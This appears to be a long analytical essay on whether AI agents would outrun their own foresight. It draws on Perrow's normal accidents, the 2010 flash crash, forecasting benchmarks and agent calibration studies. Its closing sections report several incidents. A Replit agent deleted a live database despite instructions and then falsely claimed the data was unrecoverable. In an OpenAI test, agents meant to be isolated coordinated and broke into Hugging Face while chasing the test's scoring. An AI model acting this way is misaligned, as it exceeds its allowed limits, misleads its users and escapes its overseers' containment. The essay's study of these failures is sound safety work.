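All the cases also involve human actors, so on their own they cannot show whether an artificial agent would have the same gap between power and foresight. The argument about artificial agents is more convincing if it examines what causes the gap. Every actor faces a cause that lies in the chemistry of the atmosphere, but an artificial agent may not face one that lies in elections, careers or human lifespans.

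The table applies this test to six causes in three cases: human civilisation, one capable agent, and many interacting agents with none in charge.

| Cause of the gap | Human civilisation | A single capable agent | Many interacting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative and novel effects | Yes | Yes, but it can track its own total | Yes |
| Hidden interactions and speed | Yes | Partly | Yes, and probably worse |
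| Knowledge that comes only with experience | Yes | Yes, but it may learn more from existing records | Yes, but they may pool what they learn |
| Spread responsibility and competition | Yes | No, unless it has rivals | Yes |
| Short memory and planning horizons | Yes | Depends on its design | Depends on design and competition |
| Disregard for those harmed | Often | Depends on its goals | Likely in at least one of them |

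### Causes that lie in the world

Harmful effects build up regardless of who causes them. Chlorine from CFCs would still have destroyed ozone if an artificial agent had ordered the factories to make them. Jonas wrote that what matters is "the aggregate, not the individual doer or deed", and nobody who bought a spray can in 1970 had any reason to work out the world's total CFC production. A single agent that ran every factory would have that total in its records, but it would still have to discover what the gas did in the stratosphere. Many separate agents might not even know the total, and each would have to plan for conditions that the others kept changing.

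An artificial agent would inherit only part of the problem of hidden interactions. A capable agent in charge of Three Mile Island could have read every valve position at once, and no maintenance tag would have blocked its view. Slack also depends on the operator's speed, and software could do much more than a person in the two minutes before a steam generator boils dry. A single agent might therefore manage some systems that Perrow thought nobody could. It would still not know about anything that nobody measured, such as the water level in the core.

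A more sophisticated controller can also introduce new surprises. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes bursting, a problem engineers met in the 1970s and 1980s. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, but an adaptive controller keeps estimating how the equipment responds and adjusts itself to match. While everything runs smoothly, the controller receives too little information to keep its estimates accurate, and they slowly drift. After a long quiet period, the system suddenly starts to oscillate. The oscillation supplies the missing information, so the controller corrects itself and the oscillation stops. Operators who knew only thermostats had no way to understand this, and designers could not see it by studying the controller without the equipment.

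With many agents, much of the advantage of speed disappears, because each has to deal with others that are just as fast. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for how companies should control AI agents, expresses the risk from a group as a sum:

R = Σ Rᵢ + Σ φ(i, j) + higher-order terms

Here Rᵢ is the risk from agent i on its own, and φ(i, j) is the added risk from agent i's effect on agent j. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, as it does with the parts of a nuclear plant. A company that tests each agent separately measures only the Rᵢ terms.

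The formula is an accounting tool and doesn't show that groups are dangerous. Most of the terms could be zero, and some could be negative, for instance when one agent catches another's mistakes. But there is reason to expect trouble from some of them. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) compares failures among agents to cascading failures in power grids and financial systems, except that agents may adapt to one another, which makes them harder to predict.

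Some facts do not exist until someone has tried a thing and waited. Mesothelioma takes about forty years to appear after exposure to asbestos, and an agent that thinks a thousand times faster than a doctor would still have to wait. It could, however, make better use of what people had already written down. An agent that read London's old hospital files alongside employment records might have connected the disease with asbestos years earlier.

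Multiple agents could do even better by pooling what they learn, if their owners let them. But agents built on the same underlying model may share the same false beliefs, so they could all make the same error. *The CASE Framework* recommends using different models for critical tasks.

### Causes that lie in people and institutions

When fertiliser pollutes the soil, the farmer, the manufacturer and the ministry can each blame the others. A single agent that did all three jobs would have nobody else to blame. If its parts shared information, it also could not lose a warning in a customer service department, as Babcock & Wilcox did before Three Mile Island. But developers may build one "agent" out of dozens of smaller ones that pass messages to each other, and such an agent could lose warnings as an organisation does.

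Artificial agents working together would spread responsibility much as people do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes miscoordination, such as a botched handover, from propagation, in which an error, a false belief or a malicious instruction passes from one agent to another. For example, a purchasing agent might misread a safety certificate and order the wrong solvent. The warehouse agent could then treat the order as proof that someone had checked the solvent, and the production agent could treat the delivery as proof. The solvent would reach a worker after three agents had approved it without checking it. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that human operators find such chains of error difficult to detect and correct.

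When agents compete, one that takes time to check for side effects can lose the job to one that doesn't. In an invented example, two agents want the same job, which is worth 10 units. Checking takes an hour. The first agent to finish gets the job, and they share it if they finish together. An agent that skips the check loses an average of 2 units through accidents.

| | Other agent checks | Other agent skips |
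|---|---|---|
| This agent checks | 5 | 0 |
| This agent skips | 8 | 3 |

Each agent does better by skipping the check, whatever the other does. So both skip it and get 3 units each, when they would have got 5 each if both had checked. Neither learns what the check would have found, so competition can leave a foreseeable harm unforeseen. More intelligence would not help them unless it helped them reach an agreement both could trust.

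*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes similar pressure on governments. The more a country fears that it could not strike back after a nuclear attack, the more attractive risky automation appears. A single agent with no rivals would not face this pressure. But it, or the company that built it, would probably have had rivals before then and might have skipped many checks while competing with them.

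Human memory and planning are short for reasons that need not apply to software. Inspectors retire, ministers lose elections, and a disease that takes forty years to develop outlasts most careers. An agent could keep complete records and remain in its post indefinitely. Whether it cares about the distant future depends on how its developers train it. If an agent counts each year as worth 5 per cent less than the one before, a harm of 100 units in forty years' time counts as

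100 / 1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 14

At a discount rate of 20 per cent a year, the future harm counts as less than 0.1. An agent could predict the harm perfectly and still have almost no reason to prevent it. Many agents could be patient, but if their owners keep replacing them with whichever ones earned most last quarter, the patient ones may not last.

Disregard for other people accounts for much of the harm from asbestos and leaded petrol. An artificial agent might be better or worse in this respect, depending on what it values. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. To avoid such damage, a robot has to know how much everything around it is worth compared with its task, including things its designers never mentioned. Breaking a vase to save someone's life is acceptable, for example. A robot that lacks this knowledge might foresee that the vase will fall and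 carry on cleaning.

Beck's boomerang effect gives polluters some reason for restraint, because the harm they cause can reach them too. It would hardly restrain an artificial agent that doesn't breathe and needs only electricity, chips and cooling.

Among many agents, one may cause serious harm even if most are careful. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1 per cent chance of ignoring some serious harm, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. The others might prevent the harm, but only if they notice in time.

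A single agent could thus escape most of the social causes but would keep the causes that come from the world itself, while a group of agents could have both. The group case is easier to study because simple programs have been trading with one another for decades.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the trades of more than 15,000 accounts and quoted at length from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

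At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection in case the shares it owned fell. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. According to the CFTC, an investor could set up such a program with a few clicks on a drop-down menu.

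High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast and hold little for long, bought many of the contracts at first. Together they rarely held more than 4,000, and the slower market makers held at most about half as many, so neither group could absorb the whole order. The high-frequency traders began to sell the contracts, often to each other, which produced a lot of trading but few real buyers. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) reports that the regulators compared this to a game of hot potato.

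This trading could speed up the fund's sales. Let V be the volume in one minute, B the trading that has nothing to do with the fund, and m the number of times that each contract the fund sells changes hands within the next minute. In a much simplified market,

next minute's V = B + 0.09 × m × V

If each contract changes hands once, the volume settles at about 1.1B and the fund's program sells about 0.10B a minute. If each changes hands five times, the volume settles at about 1.8B and the program sells 0.16B a minute. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, the volume never settles, and the program sells more every minute until the buyers run out. The fund's rule looked cautious because it took only a modest share of the market. But it relied on volume as a sign of willing buyers, and the hot-potato trading raised volume without adding willing buyers.

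By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen by about 5 per cent. Buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's software then stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise.

A second crisis occurred in individual shares. Many market makers had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far, and they did. Each pause protected one firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

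Kirilenko and colleagues looked for a change in the high-frequency traders' behaviour and found surprisingly little. On the day of the crash, the traders got rid of about 0.5 per cent of their holdings per second, as they had on the three previous days. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to test agents one at a time, because the traders' programs behaved normally even during the crash, and a careful inspection the day before, on 5 May, would have found nothing unusual.

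Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* reported that some traders doubted the regulators' explanation. Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from home in London, later pleaded guilty in the United States to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. Prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash. If they were right, deliberate deception was also a cause, though it would not have produced a crash without the other programs.

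The programs were far simpler than a modern AI agent and could not work out why the volume was rising. An agent that understood markets might have stopped selling. But the market makers' systems did stop, each firm deciding separately, and this left individual shares without buyers. The pause that helped was the one the exchange imposed on everyone at once. A smarter agent acting alone would have faced the same problem, since it could withdraw from the market but not make the others wait.

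### Artificial intelligence as a part and as an actor

Crashes like this led several researchers to apply Perrow's theory to AI. In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) argues that many AI systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants. People cannot see how the systems reach their decisions, and the systems act too fast for people to intervene. Their owners want performance as well as safety, and competition pushes owners to take risks. He adds that people may not recognise a near miss. An aircraft carrier's crew know when a plane has almost gone over the edge, but it is less obvious when a neural network has almost failed, so organisations may get fewer warnings to learn from.

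Maas allows two exceptions. One is when people have time to question an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, as a judge can with a computer's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend. The other is when everyone involved wants safety and shares lessons, as in much of healthcare and transport. Neither applies in a war, where he thinks competing systems could escalate a conflict before anyone intended to, in a military version of the flash crash.

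Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, expect algorithms to interact more directly as they become more common, and say it is "only a matter of time" before a normal accident occurs. This has the same weakness as Perrow's own prediction, because it gives no date. It is more useful to ask which systems are worst. Williams and Yampolskiy propose a way of rating them before anything goes wrong. Besides complexity and coupling, they ask:

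- how long an AI system's output takes to have an effect
- how much of the system's internal state people can observe
- how often anyone looks
- how easily an operator can correct a failure

Trading programs would do badly on the first of these and a film recommendation service would do fairly well on the last.

Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, draws on the Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers. He argues that because "every AI system is deployed by a human organization", the people and the software must be highly reliable together. His example is police face recognition in South Wales, which correctly identified 234 wanted people over 15 deployments but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of the alarms were wrong. Officers could tolerate that rate if they had time to check each alarm, but not when facing someone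 who may be armed, and Dietterich thinks police forces should not put such software in body cameras. He would also let AI systems monitor the human team for overconfidence and halt operations when they find it. Perrow would point out that such monitoring adds another part that can fail.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw a different lesson from past disasters, arguing that people usually knew about the hazards but failed to act because of rushed work, bad incentives or poor communication. They reject the question of risk "from AI" when it draws attention away from how people and technology interact. One of their examples is a model that American health organisations used to decide which patients needed extra care, with past spending as the measure of need. Because less is spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same illness, the model underestimated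 how ill Black patients were, even though its developers had been worried about bias.

The histories of asbestos and leaded petrol support Kroll and colleagues, as long as AI remains part of a human system. In that case, the human column of the table still applies, and the software adds speed and confusion. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends this view, describing AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of and rejecting the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future.

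Most of this research therefore does not show whether an agent that acts for itself would inherit the gap. When Maas says that AI is opaque, he means that people can't see what it is doing. An action can surprise its human operators even when the agent expected the result. To show that the agent lacks foresight, one would have to show that the result surprised the agent.

There is some reason to think an artificial agent might inherit the gap. Williams and Yampolskiy cite experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. When the right hemisphere did something for reasons the left did not know, the left confidently invented an explanation. Intelligent beings evidently need not understand their own behaviour. But this evidence comes from human brains and is a poor guide to how well an artificial agent would predict the effects of a new chemical.

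Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, come closer to treating agents as actors. In one hypothetical scenario, agents trading electricity in a smart grid might all rush in the same direction or learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement. They also noted in December 2025 that no software agent yet set its own goals without some overall goal from its developers.

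### Whether a powerful agent would see the danger coming

A serious objection from those who believe in the competence of advanced AI is that an agent able to cause a catastrophe would not cause one by accident. To cause one, it would need to run factories, deal with people who object and recover when its plans go wrong. It could do so only with an accurate model of the world, and an agent with such a model would notice that its plan was about to ruin the world.

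Perrow's theory gives this objection some support. Williams and Yampolskiy note that interactions that look complex to a beginner can become linear with experience. If interactions are hidden only from those who understand too little, a mind that understood more would miss fewer of them.

However, the objection depends on agents getting their power by understanding things, and they could also be given it. Dietterich observes that an angry man with only his fists can't hurt many people, while the same man with a machine gun can kill hundreds in minutes. He does not need to know how to make the gun. A company could likewise hand the controls of a chemical plant to an agent that was good at saving fuel but knew little about explosions.

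Even an agent that earned its power might not foresee what it did with it. Part of Jonas's explanation for why prediction lags behind invention applies to any actor. To reach a target, an agent has to be right about one outcome. To avoid all serious side effects, it has to be right about every one that its action might have. Suppose there are k of these, and the agent judges each correctly with probability r. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets them all right is

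rᵏ

An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of being right about its target, but only a 37 per cent chance of being right about all of 100 possible side effects. To raise that to 99 per cent, it would have to be wrong about each one no more than once in 10,000 times.

The agent's position is better than this suggests. Many of its errors would be false alarms, which waste time but do no damage. It also doesn't need to foresee everything, because most side effects are trivial. When Teller worried about igniting the atmosphere, his colleagues had only one question to answer, and they answered it correctly. A capable agent could concentrate on the few outcomes that would be disastrous and not try to predict the rest.

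An agent with a stake in the outcome also has a reason to look for them. The designers of the first cars would not have to live in the suburbs of the 1970s. An agent that expected to exist for centuries would have to live with its own mistakes, so it might test its plans on a small scale and avoid steps it could not undo. Let p be the probability that a plan contains a hidden disaster, d the chance that an investigation would find it, and L what the disaster would cost the agent. If the agent can avoid the disaster by dropping the plan, at little cost, an investigation is worthwhile when it costs less than

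p × d × L

If the chance of disaster (p) is one in a thousand, the chance that investigating would catch it in time (d) is one half, and the loss (L) is 10,000 units, the agent should be willing to spend up to 5 units on investigating. If the disaster would end everything the agent cares about, L is enormous and almost any investigation is worthwhile. This is the best reason to expect a powerful agent to be more careful than a human civilisation, where the people who could investigate often don't bear the loss.

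But L includes only the loss to the agent. If a plan would poison a river and the agent has no use for rivers, L is close to zero and the agent has no reason to investigate. Self-interest therefore protects people only from disasters that would also harm the agent or something it values.

The value of d matters too. Midgley could not have discovered what his refrigerant would do to ozone, however much he had cared. A much better scientist might have worked it out, or at least recognised how little anyone knew and released less of the gas. Caring about the outcome also does not guarantee finding the error. The scientists at Castle Bravo had good reason to get their calculation right, since some of their colleagues were close enough to be caught in the fallout, but they were wrong about the lithium.

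## What AI systems up to 2026 show about capability and foresight

If a more capable agent is more likely to foresee danger, AI systems should have become better at predicting as they became better at acting. Researchers have measured both abilities, but rarely in the same experiment.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures capability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon reached about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for a later Anthropic model, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended.

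An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth of the horizon mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that breaks a program can read the error message, fix the program and finish a long task without having foreseen the problem, so a longer horizon is weak evidence of better foresight. The agent is using Wildavsky's trial and error, which suits software because programmers can undo most of their mistakes.

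### Forecasting events in the news

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks for the probabilities of events that have not happened yet. Software generates its "dataset" questions from public statistics, such as share prices. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. The basic measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

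Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability a forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best AI model, GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to match superforecasters in late 2026.

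AI systems may have matched superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, scored worse than the superforecasters, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). This doesn't prove that the two forecast equally well.

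Superforecasters still ranked first overall that month. Lightning Rod, an AI forecasting company, reports that they scored 69.3 on ForecastBench's index and that the company's own model scored 67.7. According to Epoch AI, perfect forecasts score 100 on this index and uninformed guesses score 50. The superforecasters' and model's scores correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.094 and 0.104.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The AI systems have answered newer questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. The human score on market questions is also based on only 57 resolved questions.

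In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported a better Brier score on market questions for superforecasters (about 0.039) than for the best AI (0.059). By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those questions. Part of that change could be luck, because there were so few human answers to compare against.

A second competition supports the same conclusion. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth. The cup is not Metaculus's test against professionals, so the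 win doesn't mean that its projection came true nine months early. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

The same author thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. For one question, his company's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. He estimates that a model can do a week of his own research in half an hour.

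A forecaster can also do well on market questions by copying the market's current price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a self-published preprint, claims that leading models add almost nothing to that price and that newer models add no more than older ones. However, FutureSearch increased the value of a $100,000 portfolio by 6 per cent between June and September by betting against prices its AI flagged as wrong, and a developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Such stories are poor evidence because losses are rarely reported.

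Even with these doubts, ForecastBench is good evidence that general-purpose models have become much better at predicting events. It is harder for a model to predict the consequences of its own actions.

### Why predicting consequences is different

In a forecasting tournament, someone else writes the questions, but an agent about to act has to think of them itself. A superb forecaster of refrigerator sales would not have helped Midgley's team unless someone had also asked what their refrigerant gas did in the stratosphere. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane of the forecasting company Mantic says that advanced models can now formulate their own questions about the future. Tournament scores don't measure how often those questions include the one that matters.

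An agent also needs to know what difference its action will make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, distinguishes ordinary forecasts from conditional and causal ones. A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if a second event happens, while a causal forecast estimates how much the second event changes the chance of the first.

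Suppose that half of 200 fields have pests. Farmers spray 80 of the infested fields and 20 of the clean ones. The harvest then fails at these rates:

| Fields | Sprayed | Not sprayed |
|---|---|---|
| Infested | 40% of 80 | 60% of 20 |
| Clean | 5% of 20 | 5% of 80 |
| All | 33% | 16% |

A good conditional forecaster would correctly predict that sprayed fields are about twice as likely to fail as unsprayed ones. An agent that treated this difference as the effect of spraying would stop spraying, even though it prevents a third of the failures in infested fields.

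About a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, the institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. The post reports that the experts expected gradual improvement but did not know how far it had gone. Combining many conditional forecasts, each covering a different mixture of circumstances, might produce a causal forecast. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 mixtures, which would be tedious for people to work through, but a computer could do it with enough computation.

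Such forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens. They can then compare the prediction with the decision's true causal effect in the game, although a game leaves out many of the ways the real world can surprise people.

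Researchers also prefer questions that resolve soon, but a technology's harms can take decades to appear, as the cancers caused by asbestos did. There may be no similar cases from which to estimate their probability. Astral Codex Ten notes that human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, perhaps because they rely too much on past rates of progress. If so, their usual method fails where the future is least like the past, which was Jonas's worry about relying on experience.

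### Whether models can predict their own success

A narrower test is whether a model can predict if it will succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming problems before they attempted it. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing problems they could solve from those they could not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models showed some improvement.

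In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline a series of nine contracts. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, so a contract with a probability p of success had an expected profit of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The researchers chose contracts that each model could complete half the time. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one with perfect foresight would accept only the contracts it would complete and average 50 cents per contract offered. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to decline about half the contracts and made money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting them and earned roughly nothing. Both models' choices made sense given the chances of success they reported, but those estimates were too high.

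Sonnet improved mostly by declining more contracts, and hardly got better at telling good ones from bad ones. Jonas would approve of this caution, because holding back can limit losses even when foresight has not improved.

In the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to update their estimates while fixing bugs in real software. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

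*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found large errors in newer models too. Coding agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent, built on the same model, then reviewed the finished work and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
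| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Anyone who knew the actual success rates could correct these averages by lowering every estimate. But this would not help to find the faulty programs, which the agents were bad at finding. In random pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, GPT's reviewer gave the successful one the higher estimate only about 58 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. An agent that inspected the software before anyone attempted the task did slightly better, at 62 per cent. The same small advantage appeared in all three models, but with 100 tasks it could be chance.

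One possible explanation is that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one case, the agent that assessed the task beforehand identified the main difficulty and gave a 45 per cent chance of success. The reviewer gave 82 per cent after seeing a neat solution, but the solution failed. Asking reviewers to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

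Consulting several models gave little protection against error. In 87 per cent of cases, all three models agreed before any work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. This illustrates the danger that agents may pool their errors as well as their knowledge.

These studies suggest that foresight did not automatically improve with capability among models from about 2024 to early 2026. They are weak evidence about far more capable systems, because ForecastBench scores changed considerably within a year and developers may well train models to predict their own failures once someone measures them.

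Such training might still not teach agents to foresee side effects. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes scoring an agent's confidence at every step against whether it eventually solves the task. Under this rule, an agent that correctly predicted it would repair a website could get a perfect score even if it deleted the customer records while doing so.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

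An agent that behaves differently on each attempt has a further difficulty. To predict the effects of its next action, it first has to predict the action. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this kind of inconsistency by splitting models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left has high bias. One whose arrows land all around the target has high variance. The researchers called variance's share of the total "error-incoherence":

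error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and attitudes to AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance.

Longer answers may come from harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were again less consistent, although their average accuracy was similar. But some questions may have several wrong answers that only a long argument makes plausible, in which case the variation would come partly from the questions.

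In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected statistically, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Perrow might agree. But *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that their measure, error-incoherence, is only the share of total error that comes from variance. If an older model has a bias² of 6 and a variance of 4, and a newer one has 0.2 and 0.8, error-incoherence doubles from 40 to 80 per cent, even though the newer model has a tenth of the total error and a fifth of the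 variance. The measure would also rate a broken model that always gives the same answer as perfectly coherent.

One of the researchers later agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied. The finding about long tasks is still useful, because companies increasingly give agents such tasks. But it doesn't show whether the agents failed to foresee what their actions would lead to, because a careless agent and a well-informed but erratic one could produce the same variance.

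### Predicting a broken rule before acting

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing foresight about side effects. Each of seven models received a situation, a proposed action and usually a set of safety rules, then predicted whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The tests covered up to six steps ahead in computer-based work and up to three in household tasks.

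Predictions for later steps were substantially worse than those for the immediate one. Good overall accuracy could also hide missed dangers. If 10 of 100 steps are risky, a model that labels every step safe is 90 per cent accurate but detects none of the risky steps.

In another experiment, the researchers let agents use such predictions while working. When the forecast was only advice, two of the four agents followed the rules for computer-based work less well than they did without it. When a forecast of trouble could block an action, all four followed those rules better. GPT-5.6-Terra's rule-following score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, but its task-completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. This method also processed more than six times as much text on average. Results on the household tasks were mixed.

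Some of the gains remained even when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so the gains may not have come from foresight. Perhaps having to reconsider an action helped the agents, regardless of the warning's content.

Like Buckley's audit of environmental impact statements, the experiment can score only the dangers that someone thought to list. It also covers only one point in time. Nearly every kind of forecast gets worse further ahead, so the decline over six steps doesn't show that power is outgrowing foresight. To show that, someone would have to repeat the test on successive generations of models and find that the distance over which they can act was growing faster than the distance over which they can predict.

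### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

Some harmful actions involve risks that the model can describe perfectly well. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, built 328 test cases from simulated tasks in which agents had done something risky. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. The researchers gave the models three tests:

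- **Knowledge:** when they read a short description of the situation and the action, the models recognised the risk more than 98 per cent of the time.
- **Identification:** when they read the full record of what an agent had done, they recognised it 78 per cent of the time on average.
- **Execution:** when they had to continue the task themselves from just before the risky action, they acted safely only 13 per cent of the time on average.

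Even if every safe action came in a case where the model had also recognised the risk, there would be at least

78% − 13% = 65%

of cases in which a model could recognise the risk when asked but did not act safely when working. The gap between recognising and acting was no smaller in more capable models.

The models may have failed to foresee these consequences rather than disregarded them. A person can know that a cooker left on may start a fire and still leave the house without thinking about it. The test shows that the models had the relevant knowledge, but not that they used it to predict what would happen before they acted. The remedy supports this reading to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of safe action rose from 18 to 80 per cent when a second copy of the model checked each proposed action with the help of a short summary, even though the check added no new facts about the world.

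Tang and colleagues built the cases from tasks that had already gone wrong, and an action passed only if another language model gave it the highest safety score, so the 13 per cent does not estimate how often agents behave safely in ordinary use. The models dated from 2023 to early 2025. The gap still matters, because better forecasts would not help an agent that never uses them.

### Coding agents that destroyed data

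In July 2025 the American investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, even though Lemkin later restored it.

The harm was foreseeable, and Lemkin had given an instruction that would have prevented it if the agent had followed it. When he asked why it had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This explanation is little use as evidence, because a language model, like the patients with separated brain hemispheres, can invent a plausible reason afterwards. Without a record of what the agent predicted before it deleted the database, nobody can tell whether it foresaw the loss.

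Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones, so that the same mistake would do less damage. Like the lifeboats that Dulac and colleagues recommend, the separation helps whatever the cause of the mistake.

A second case from that month looks more like a failure of foresight. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By his account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed. Each file it moved then took the same name and overwrote the previous one, so only the last file was left.

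On that account, the agent had a false belief about the computer and predicted the wrong result. It could easily have foreseen the consequence, because a single command would have shown that the folder did not exist. More capability might well prevent this kind of error, but it is less clear that it would prevent errors like the Replit one, where the relevant instruction was already available.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

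The most serious of these incidents began as an OpenAI test of how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the technical report it published in August.

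In August, METR published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, and less to steal its answers.

The agents were trying to get in, so the break-in was not a side effect. Their capability exceeded the foresight of their developer, OpenAI, which had expected the test to stay contained. The break-in surprised OpenAI but may not have surprised the agents.

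METR's finding about motive also leaves open whether the agents foresaw the harm to Hugging Face. They could have predicted it and given it no weight, or concentrated so completely on the scoring that they made no prediction about it. Only in the first case would they have disregarded a consequence. To determine which happened, investigators would need evidence of what the agents expected to happen to the company, but an agent's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced it.

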